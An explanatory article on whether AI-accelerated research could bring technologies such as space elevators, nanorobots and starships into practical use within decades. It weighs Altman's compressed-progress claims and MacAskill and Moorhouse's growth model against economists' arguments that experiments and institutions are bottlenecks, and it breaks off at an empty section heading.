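# Could AI-driven science make science-fiction technologies practical within decades?

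## What the question asks

Science-fiction technologies are those that novelists and speculative engineers have long described but that do not yet exist in usable form, such as space elevators, robots smaller than a cell and ships that travel between the stars. Leaders of AI companies and some researchers now say that AI could compress a century or more of scientific progress into a few years, and so bring some of these technologies into use within decades. Others answer that experiments, construction, regulation and physical law will determine how quickly they arrive, however capable AI becomes.

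Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a version of the hopeful view on 6 December 2026 on The a16z Show, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's podcast. He said that with enough computing power and a stream of data to learn from, the next generation of AI models will invent things that people could not invent before. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his examples, from video games and computer chips to "maybe space elevators or nanobots or some other sci-fi sounding thing". A space elevator is a cable from the ground far into space, which vehicles would climb instead of riding a rocket. Nanobots, or nanorobots, are machines small enough to work among cells or molecules. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman also expects the common cold to disappear.

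EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026) reported Altman as saying that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress. Two other sources show him being less definite. In 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the conversation, a host brings up a thousand years of invention squeezed into one, and Altman answers that people will struggle to judge how far AI compresses progress. Sanders quotes him in English: "is that a thousand years or a hundred years or something else". A tenfold range that also allows for "something else" is hardly a forecast, and Altman seems sure of little about the number except that it is large.

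Altman also named two limits. Computing power is the bottleneck for now, according to EconoTimes, because the method he has in mind uses as many as 10,000 AI agents on a single problem, though new data centres should ease the shortage. The other limit is institutions, which may not absorb discoveries as fast as machines make them. A drug candidate that AI found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) reports that in August he admitted he had expected a rapid shake-up of the software industry after GPT-4's release in 2023, and had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. For example, he himself still handled email by copying and pasting, though he had OpenAI's coding agent at hand.

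A week before the podcast, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a cap on how much smarter than people AI may become. If governments or companies adopted one, the pace of discovery would also depend on where they set it.

### Four meanings of "possible"

Altman said such things might be "all of a sudden possible". "Possible" can describe at least four widely separated stages in a technology's development.

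At the earliest stage, known physics allows a technology, but nobody has made any part of it work. One example is a probe that reaches another star within a human lifetime. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, notes that physics limits how fast such probes could travel but doesn't rule out sending them eventually. At the speed of Voyager 1, the spacecraft now farthest from Earth, the trip to the nearest star would take about 75,000 years.

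The next stage is a laboratory demonstration, in which researchers produce the effect under conditions chosen to suit it. Invisibility reached this stage in 2006, when researchers from Duke University and Imperial College London steered microwaves around a small object, partly hiding it at that wavelength. The object was still visible to the human eye, which cannot see microwaves, and there is still no wearable invisibility cloak.

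A working prototype is a complete version of a technology that can be tested doing its job under real conditions. For drugs, a close equivalent is a compound in a large clinical trial, such as rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine designed with generative AI to treat a progressive lung disease. Insilico announced in September 2026 that the first patient had received it in a new trial, which Sanders says is planned to include 320 patients and last 52 weeks. Chemists can make the drug and patients can take it, but doctors do not yet know whether it is effective and safe enough to prescribe.

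A technology is practical once it works reliably outside the laboratory at an affordable cost. Powered flight has long been practical, but the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was a prototype whose longest flight on the first day lasted 59 seconds. Developing it into commercial air travel took better engines, airfields, factories, pilots and safety rules, and involved many crashes.

Each step needs a different kind of work. Reasoning and calculation do much to move an idea towards the laboratory, while the last step depends on production costs, regulators and customers. If an AI system produced a sound design for a space elevator tomorrow, that would be a great discovery, but the elevator would still be at an early stage. Altman's drug example distinguishes discovery from practical use, but his remark about elevators and nanobots doesn't specify which he means. A claim that technologies will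 be practical within decades has to be about the final stage.

### What physics rules out

Some technologies in science fiction may never reach even the earliest stage. In *Physics of the Impossible* (2008), the physicist Michio Kaku sorted science-fiction technologies into three classes.

- Class I holds technologies that are impossible today but break no known law of physics. Kaku thought some might arrive, in a limited form, within a century or two. Skeptic magazine's summary of the class includes force fields, invisibility, teleportation, robots, antimatter and starships.
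- Class II holds those at the edge of what physicists understand, such as time travel and faster-than-light travel. Kaku put them thousands to millions of years away. The Christian Science Monitor's *The impossible physics of Harry Potter* conveys the scale with one of the projects a civilisation might need to take on first: particle accelerators measured in light-years.
- Class III holds those that contradict known laws. It has two members, perpetual-motion machines and precognition (seeing the future). If either proved possible, Kaku wrote in a line that the Los Angeles Times (2008) quoted, it would mean "a fundamental shift in our understanding of physics".

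Faster-than-light travel shows why Class II is needed. In Einstein's special relativity, the energy of motion of a ship with mass *m* and speed *v* is (γ − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). As *v* approaches *c*, γ grows without limit, so no amount of fuel can push the ship to the speed of light or past it. This limit alone would put faster-than-light travel in Class III, but it holds only "locally", as Kaku puts it in his article *The Physics of Interstellar Travel*, meaning that nothing can outrun light through its own patch of space. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, allows space itself to bend, and its equations have solutions in which a tunnel connects distant places. Nobody knows whether such a tunnel could form or stay open, and it might take the energy of an entire star.

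Starships that stay below the speed of light belong to Class I, and the same formula gives the energy they need. A ship of 1,000 tonnes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, roughly three-quarters of all the energy humanity uses in a year. It would take more than 40 years to reach the nearest star and would need about as much energy again to stop there. Such a trip is physically possible, but the energy and time required are a fair reason to doubt that anyone will make it by 2050.

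Fusion power, which would make electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, also fits Class I. The Sun runs on fusion and physicists have produced it in laboratories, but no one has built a power station that can sell fusion electricity at a competitive price. Class I therefore includes both a starship that exists only in calculations and an energy source on which engineers are already spending billions. Kaku's classes are good for separating technologies that known physics forbids from those that are only difficult to build. They give little indication of how difficult each one is, and his dates are guesses about how quickly human researchers would develop them.

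AI might change those dates. More intelligence can lead to a lighter material, a cheaper engine or a better sequence of experiments, and so bring anything in Class I sooner. It cannot lower the energy of a moving ship below what the formula requires. Sometimes it helps most by quickly showing that an approach won't work. In the 1930s, British scientists investigated a "death ray", a beam of radio waves that would destroy enemy aircraft. Physics World's *Mission impossible* recounts that they soon found it impossible, but discovered a way of detecting aircraft that became radar.

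One objection is that known physics might be wrong. Altman relayed a view from inside OpenAI that most things the laws of physics do not forbid will turn out to be achievable, and that the laws may allow more than people suppose. History gives this some support. Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, declared heavier-than-air flying machines impossible, but that was bad engineering judgement. No physical law ruled them out, and birds could already fly. The age of the Sun is a better example. Physicists of Kelvin's time calculated that the Sun could not have shone for billions of years, because they knew of no fuel that would last that long. They did not know about nuclear fusion. Its discovery added a source of energy but left the conservation of energy intact, so perpetual-motion machines remained impossible. AI may well find more surprises of this sort, but nobody can predict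 when.

### Why fiction settles nothing

People often dismiss an idea by calling it science fiction, but that is a poor reason to reject it. H. G. Wells wrote about nuclear bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, though his burned for days instead of exploding all at once. In 1939 Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt to urge that the United States try to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium. *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?* suggests that he might have thrown the letter away if he had first met the idea in Wells. On this view, a technology's appearance in science fiction doesn't show that it will or won't be built.

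A fact is evidence for a claim only if it turns up more often when the claim is true than when it is false. Novelists choose devices that make a good story, and a time machine can do that as well as an aeroplane, so a device's appearance in a novel is little evidence that it can be built. When a novelist does know something about what is possible, the knowledge usually comes from science. Wells took his bomb from the chemist Frederick Soddy's writing on radium, which would have been a better guide for a sceptic in 1914 than the novel.

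The list of science-fiction technologies is biased towards hard cases, because people stop calling a device science fiction once it works. Aeroplanes and Moon rockets have left the list, while impossible devices such as perpetual motion machines stay on it. Collections of old predictions that came true have the opposite bias, because people remember that H. G. Wells predicted the atomic bomb and forget the predictions that failed.

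### What AI does now, and how to measure its help

The leading AI systems of late 2026 are large models that companies run as agents, which plan a task, use software tools and work through many steps with little supervision. They write software and find serious flaws in it. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) covers critical vulnerabilities that models found in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Models have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and Altman describes watching one write more than ten million lines of machine-checkable proof within hours. In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Nearly all of this work happens on computers, where a program can often check an answer at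 once. Altman expects large advances in biology and medicine too, but he said he did not know how much progress would slow once research had to wait for data from the physical world, and that experts he had heard disagreed widely.

Research effort is the total thinking that people and AI put into research, measured in human-researcher equivalents. If a group of AI agents does as much thinking in a month as 1,000 human researchers, it adds 1,000 to research effort, whether the group has ten agents or 10,000. Because research effort measures work rather than results, doubling it doesn't necessarily double the number of discoveries.

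A bottleneck is the input or step that limits the speed of the whole, however fast the others become. A project might take twelve years, with five spent thinking and seven spent testing, building and waiting for approval. If AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, the project takes 5/*s* + 7 years. A tenfold gain cuts the total to seven and a half years, and a thousandfold gain cuts it to just over seven. Faster thinking alone can never make the project twice as fast. To finish it a hundred times faster, every step, including the tests and the approval, would have to fit into about six weeks, whereas rentosertib's trial alone lasts 52 weeks.

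Believers in the compressed century have two replies to this arithmetic. The first is that a hundred times as many projects could run in parallel, each at its old speed, and together produce a century's worth of results in a year. This works only when projects don't have to wait for one another's findings. The second is that the seven years could shrink, because better reasoning might identify the few experiments that matter or replace some of them with simulation. Optimists and their critics disagree mainly about how far better reasoning can do this.

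## The case for a century of progress in a decade

In March 2025, the research group Forethought, which studies how the world could prepare for advanced AI, published a detailed argument for the compressed century, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). The paper argues that a hundred years of technological progress will probably follow within about a decade of human parity, the point at which AI systems together do as much research-relevant thinking as all human researchers. It calls such a large and sustained rise in the rate of progress a technology explosion. To illustrate this pace, it compresses the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific then happens in late 1925, the first Moon landing in mid-1929, and the first atomic bomb test about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

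The calculation behind the claim uses a narrower measure of progress, total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume it normally grows by 1.25% a year, so a century of progress multiplies it by about 3.5. Because total factor productivity is an average over the whole economy, a century of progress in this sense need not include any particular invention.

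### How fast research effort grows

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, doubling roughly every 18 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year when they wrote. They get this figure by multiplying the yearly growth in hardware for running AI models, about 2.5-fold, by the yearly growth in how much work of a given quality a model can do on the same hardware, about tenfold.

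The tenfold figure comes from trends in training. Each year, the largest training runs used about 4.5 times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance to about a third. Together these multiply to a yearly gain of more than tenfold. Judging from past models, each doubling of this combined measure roughly halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability. Prices are consistent with this. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-3.5, and less than three years later the same number of tokens from a better model cost about $0.04.

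With growth this fast, AI could go from doing a small share of research to doing most of it within a few years. If AI systems did as much research as 100,000 people and their effort grew 25-fold a year, they would match the roughly ten million human researchers in about 17 months. Human research effort would take some 80 years to grow 25-fold. The true rate for AI might be higher, because developers can use efficiency gains to run smarter models instead of more copies of the same one.

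MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity likely within two decades and possible well within one. They describe two scenarios for the ten years after it:

- In the conservative scenario, limits on electricity have stopped training runs from growing. Efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year and the hardware for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade.
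- In the aggressive scenario, AI also speeds up research on AI. Effort grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

### How the growth rates look in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, has newer figures for most of these quantities. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, slightly faster than the paper's 4.5-fold. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest annual growth at 2.6-fold for total computing capacity and 4.6-fold for the capacity to run AI agents. The paper's hardware figure therefore still looks reasonable, though it may be low for agents.

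Efficiency is much harder to measure. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reviews estimates of how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the computing needed to train a model of given ability. The estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between twofold and 50-fold, though he warns that his guess might change from day to day. MacAskill and Moorhouse used threefold for algorithms. They mentioned another threefold for improvements made after the main training run, but left it out of their 25-fold total. The two multiply to ninefold, close to Ho's guess. Even if efficiency only doubled each year, as at the bottom of Ho's range, 2.5-fold growth in hardware would give fivefold growth in research effort, the same as in the conservative scenario.

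A weakness of that scenario is its assumption that efficiency will keep improving after training runs stop growing, because efficiency gains may be linked to that growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues re-examined an estimate that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, based on experiments on small models and a survey of other work. Much of the rest came from designs whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. In one comparison that Ho describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger.

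If training runs stopped growing, one source of efficiency gains might disappear too. Ho thinks much of the measured gain came from better training data, which may depend less on scale. Even if efficiency stopped improving altogether, hardware that doubled every year would raise research effort about 1,000-fold in a decade.

Even that may be difficult to sustain. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* models a slowdown in which each tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of computing power adds a year to the time needed to plan and build it. Research also competes with other uses of AI for hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research keeps a roughly constant share of the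 hardware. If paying customers take a larger share, research effort will grow more slowly than the total amount of hardware.

### The idea production function

A ten-million-fold rise in research effort would not make progress ten million times faster. To estimate what it would do, MacAskill and Moorhouse use an idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of technological progress to research effort and to the progress already made:

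growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. The usual explanation is that researchers find the easy ideas first. The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. As MacAskill and Moorhouse report it, the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant. In other words, it took about 20 times the effort to keep progress going at the same speed.

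λ measures how much researchers get in one another's way when more of them work at once, mainly by duplicating work. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. With λ at 0.75, the value that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, doubling effort makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, and a hundredfold increase makes it about 32 times as fast. With λ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase makes it only ten times as fast.

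The two exponents are hard to estimate separately, because a slowdown in progress per researcher could come from either. Bloom and his co-authors put β at 3.1 if λ is 1, and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. Both pairs fit the same history, since each gives ordinary productivity growth of about 1.3% a year when research effort grows 4% a year. With the second pair, each time technology doubles, society needs about nine times as much research effort to maintain its rate of progress.

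For AI researchers, λ could be higher or lower than for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu suggesting that about half of the apparent duplication effect among humans arises because a growing profession takes in less able researchers. Copies of an AI model don't get worse as their number rises, which would put λ closer to 1. But copies also tend to think alike, which could lower λ. Trammell (2026) suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with him.

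### A worked example

Suppose that human research effort has been growing at a steady rate *n*, so that technology improves at the constant rate λ*n*/β. From human parity onwards, total effort grows at a faster rate *r* for *T* years. The equation is easiest to solve for *A*^β, which rises each year by β*kR*^λ. Adding up those increases, and dividing the total progress by what an ordinary year brings, gives:

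equivalent years of ordinary progress = (1/(λ*n*)) × ln[1 + (*n*/*r*)(e^(λ*rT*) − 1)]

The rates are continuous, ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The formula does not include β because a higher β makes every advance harder but also makes an ordinary year's progress smaller, and the two effects cancel.

If *n* is 0.04 and effort rises 1,000-fold over ten years, doubling every year, then *r* is 0.69 and *n*/*r* is 0.058. When λ is 1, e^(λ*rT*) is 1,000, the bracket comes to about 59, and its logarithm is about 4.1. Dividing by 0.04 gives roughly 100 years of progress. When λ is 0.5, e^(λ*rT*) is only about 32, the bracket comes to 2.8, and the answer is about 50 years. The table gives the results for this case and for the two scenarios.

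| Rise in research effort over ten years | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 50 years | 80 years | 100 years |
| Ten-million-fold (conservative) | 220 years | 280 years | 310 years |
| Hundred-trillion-fold (aggressive) | 590 years | 660 years | 700 years |

Large differences in research effort produce much smaller differences in progress, so the conclusion is fairly robust to errors in the growth rates. The conservative scenario has 10,000 times the final effort of the 1,000-fold case but yields only three to four times as many years of progress. Even the 1,000-fold case, which includes no efficiency gains, yields at least half a century of progress.

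The value of λ mainly affects how long progress takes to speed up. If fast growth in effort continued indefinitely, technology would eventually advance *r*/*n* times as fast as before, whatever λ was. In the conservative scenario that ratio is about 40, so a decade at full speed would be worth 400 years. The totals for the decade are lower because progress starts slowly. With λ at 0.75, the first two years bring only seven or eight years' worth of progress, so people might not notice much at first. The first five years bring about 80 years' worth, and the last five about 200.

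MacAskill and Moorhouse give their own calculations in two footnotes, both with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. In one, they estimate that productivity in the conservative scenario would end the decade about 50 times higher, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. The formula gives slightly less, about 280 years.

The other footnote estimates how much effort must rise to produce a century of progress, and here the paper and the formula differ more. The paper's figure is 600-fold or more, while the formula gives about 2,700-fold if effort grows at a steady rate. The figures differ mainly because MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that effort jumps about 21-fold at the start and then grows 40% a year, so much of the extra effort is at work for the whole decade. They add that steady growth of around 100% a year would also be enough, but the formula gives only about 80 years of progress for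 that. Both requirements are far below the ten-million-fold rise in the conservative scenario.

### Whether a million researchers can work at once

A more serious doubt is whether the equation holds for very large increases in research effort. Bloom and his co-authors studied a period in which effort rose about 20-fold, but MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the equation to a ten-million-fold rise. With λ fixed, each doubling of effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers are already at work.

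Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this implausible. He imagines today's engineers trying to speed up production at a robot factory. No matter how many join the team, they cannot double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, often over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more people work on the problem at once, but someone has to develop them first. Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology. If they improve as quickly as research effort grows, the standard result holds. If they lag somewhat behind, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they lag far enough behind, progress speeds up but does not keep accelerating. Nobody has good measurements of how quickly they improve. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technology explosion,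 and notes that AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than people because they can share notes and code instantly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a version of this objection in another footnote, crediting Trammell with the point. They replaced *R*^λ with a logarithm, so that each doubling of effort adds a fixed amount to the rate of progress instead of multiplying it, and they ignored the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then lifts productivity growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times the ordinary rate, but only by the end of the decade. If effort climbs steadily, the ten years add up to about 70 years of progress, and the growing difficulty of finding ideas would reduce that further. They concede that on this version "the case no longer seems clear". Their main conclusion therefore depends on how the equation behaves far outside the range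 of the evidence, which makes a footnote an odd place for this result.

### Their answer to slow experiments

All these calculations treat research as if it were only thinking, but researchers also need equipment, materials and time for tests to finish. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that these needs will make progress slower than the basic equation implies. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, for several reasons.

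Their first reply is that overall progress is an average over many fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and computational biology could add up to a century's worth even with no progress at all in medicine or particle physics. This is a good answer to doubts about the average, but it is little help with science-fiction technologies, because progress in a field like economics won't make it possible to build a space elevator. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the average itself is also a problem, because an industry that becomes far more productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, and its later gains then count for less.

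They also expect simulations and existing data to replace some experiments. They think good simulations could stand in for physical tests in fields such as materials science, robotics and the study of how drugs behave in the body. Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which researchers have used to predict more than 200 million structures. They estimate that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. But its developers trained it on structures that laboratories had already worked out, so existing data can replace new experiments only in fields where someone has collected enough of it. Experiments also still reveal details that AlphaFold doesn't predict.

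The third reply is that abundant thinking makes each experiment more useful. If laboratory time were the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, where people, and later robots, could run more experiments in parallel under the direction of AI scientists. The gain from better planning depends on how wasteful today's experiments are. It could be tenfold if researchers now run ten experiments to learn what one well-chosen experiment could have shown, but would be much smaller if most of their experiments are already necessary.

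The basic equation leaves all of this out. Its only inputs are research effort and the current level of technology, so it treats mathematics and medicine alike and has no terms for equipment, waiting time or the quality of experiments. To allow for all these complications at once, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the increase in effort needed for a century of progress from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. They compare this with a low-end projection of ten-billion-fold growth, although their table gives ten-million-fold for the conservative scenario. The smaller figure still leaves room for a 1,000-fold error.

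Another footnote gives some reasoning for the tenfold allowance. It models research effort as *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3, where *C* is thinking and *P* is physical labour and equipment. The exponents reflect the share of research spending that goes on labour, about 70% in American data. If *P* stays fixed, thinking has to grow about 43% faster to maintain the same rate of progress, which comes to roughly a tenfold difference over a decade. Applying the same split to the worked example, with λ at 0.75, reduces the conservative scenario from 280 years of progress to about 170. On these assumptions, a century of progress in a decade would be possible even with no increase in physical labour or equipment.

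That result depends on how easily thinking can replace equipment. Under the formula behind it, a team that lost 90% of its physical resources could compensate with 2.7 times as much thinking, and a team that lost 99.9% would need only about 19 times as much. The first may be realistic in some fields, but the second is implausible in any field that relies on experiments. Models in which steps such as year-long clinical trials limit the pace of progress allow far less acceleration.

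## The case that experiments and institutions will set the pace

Many economists and scientists doubt that faster thinking will bring a century of progress in a decade, even if AI does most of the reasoning in research. Researchers also have to grow cells, build prototypes, recruit patients and win approval, and the doubters expect those steps to take nearly as long as they do now.

The twelve-year project described earlier includes seven years of testing, building and review, so even instant discovery would make it only 12/7, or about 1.7, times as fast. In general, if nobody can shorten a fraction *f* of a project's time, the project can go at most 1/*f* times as fast. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors can speed up a program.

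The delays add up when each project depends on the one before. Suppose engineers need five generations of a medical nanorobot, and can design each one only after seeing the trial results of the last. At twelve years a generation, the work takes 60 years. If the thinking were instant, it would take 35. A company that ran a thousand of these programmes in parallel would learn far more, but it would still wait 35 years for the fifth generation.

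### Thinking and experiments as complements

Economists call two inputs complements when more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A common formula for this is:

output = [*a*·*C*^ρ + (1 − *a*)·*E*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *C* is thinking, *E* is experimental capacity (laboratories, instruments, test subjects) and *a* is the weight on thinking. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily thinking and experimental capacity can replace each other. At ρ = 1, they are perfect substitutes. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes *C*^*a* × *E*^(1−*a*), the kind MacAskill and Moorhouse used to allow for scarce equipment. Below zero, thinking and experiments are complements.

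With ρ at −1 and *a* at 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2*CE*/(*C* + *E*). If *C* and *E* both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much thinking raises it to 1.82, and a hundred times as much to 1.98. Unlimited thinking raises it only to 2, twice the experimental capacity.

That ceiling depends heavily on ρ. With equal weights, it is 1.4 at ρ = −2, 4 at ρ = −0.5 and about 1,000 at ρ = −0.1, and there is no ceiling at ρ = 0. If thinking rises ten-million-fold, with a weight of 0.7 on thinking and *E* fixed, output rises about 80,000-fold at ρ = 0 but only 3.3-fold at ρ = −1. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is therefore about the value of ρ, which arguments about how clever AI will become don't help to settle.

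### How much of research AI would have to take over

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) chapter, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models how such bottlenecks would affect a laboratory with a fixed budget. He treats research as many tasks, some done by machines and some by people. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the tasks limit one another. He mostly sets this last quantity to a value equivalent to ρ = −1.

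Equipment, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending. If every machine became infinitely productive but people kept all their present tasks, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Eliminating the delay from machine tasks would speed research up 1.5-fold, and spending the money saved on the tasks that people do would bring another 1.5-fold gain. If only half the machine tasks were suitable for AI, and the rest still needed microscopes, particle accelerators and similar equipment, research would go at most 1.44 times as fast.

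Much larger gains are possible when AI also takes over people's tasks. The table gives the upper limits from Jones's formula, for AI that is infinitely good at the tasks it does. The last column extends his 1.44 case in the same way.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | All machine tasks improve without limit | Half of machine tasks stay as they are |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times as fast | 1.44 times |
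| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| All | no limit | 36 times |

In this model, the share of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. AI must take over about half of human research tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible, and even then it would have to be infinitely productive at them. If it took over 80%, a tenfold improvement in machine productivity would be enough. This is less pessimistic than the twelve-year project calculation, and a believer in the compressed century could accept most of it. But the last column assumes that laboratories can buy more equipment at today's prices. If they couldn't buy any more, the 36 in the bottom row would fall to 6.

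Jones takes the value of −1 mainly from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They found complementarity in every one of the hundreds of scientific and technological fields they examined, with the typical field near −1. However, their estimates are based on differences between members of research teams, so they measure how far a strong researcher can make up for a weak one. That may be a poor guide to how far a simulation can replace a laboratory.

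His other evidence is less formal. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. AlphaFold is a more recent test, since it made protein structures very easy to predict. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, find that laboratories still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and use the predictions to help. Basic research on proteins that previously had no known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to other proteins, but Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had shifted toward those proteins. The predictions seem to complement experiments more than replace them, though drug development is slow and may still respond.

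Benjamin Jones adds that bottlenecks can be nested, so faster discovery in one field may do little for a goal that depends on many. People who escape heart disease may still develop cancer or dementia. Greatly extending lives would therefore require progress against all such diseases, and the one with the slowest progress would limit the gains most.

### Weak links in the wider economy

Charles Jones of Stanford University applies the same reasoning to whole economies, calling the slowest essential tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) he points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his historical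 argument. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and the arrival of electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers during that time did not change the long-run rate.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely productive at some of its tasks. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ (sigma) equals 1/(1 − ρ). Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5 (ρ = −1), unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2%. If machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, the gain would be 50% with the same σ, or just under 20% with their preferred σ of 0.3.

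These are one-off gains from perfecting a fixed set of tasks. Jones and Tonetti find that past growth came mostly from using machines for new tasks. They estimate that if automation had stopped spreading in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023, however much the existing machines improved. The 87% is a rough figure because they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, a step they call "heroic measurement".

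Their projections for the future, in a draft marked preliminary, cover a very wide range:

- If AI continues historical patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, income then becomes infinite before 2060, which is the model's way of showing growth without any limit.

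Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives 13% by 2040 for the fastest case, apparently from a different version, and argues that even this is too slow. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, because they think automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links. The second projection shows that weak links delay an explosion without necessarily preventing it. Whether and when one occurs depends on how quickly AI and robots take over the last weak links.

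GDP is also only an indirect measure of progress toward science-fiction technologies. A drug that added ten healthy years to people's lives might barely change it. Conversable Economist makes a related point when it suggests that gains in health could matter more than growth. Slow economic growth would not, then, prove that a particular invention was late.

Daron Acemoglu, another prominent growth economist, is more doubtful about the near future. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, quote his 2024 estimate of cumulative ten-year gains from AI of at most 0.55% in total factor productivity and 0.90% in GDP. He left out any effect on the process of science, because large advances of that kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". Since he assumed that AI would not speed up science in that period, his figures are not evidence that it won't. AI's recent proofs make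 the assumption look wrong for mathematics, though it could still hold for fields that depend on experiments.

Agrawal and colleagues take a middle position. They divide research into choosing questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them, and they expect some of this work to need scientists' judgement for about ten more years, especially where data are scarce. But the basic version of their model multiplies the productivities of the four stages together. A tenfold gain in design would therefore make science ten times as productive even if testing did not improve, so testing is a much weaker bottleneck than in Benjamin Jones's model.

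### More papers without more progress

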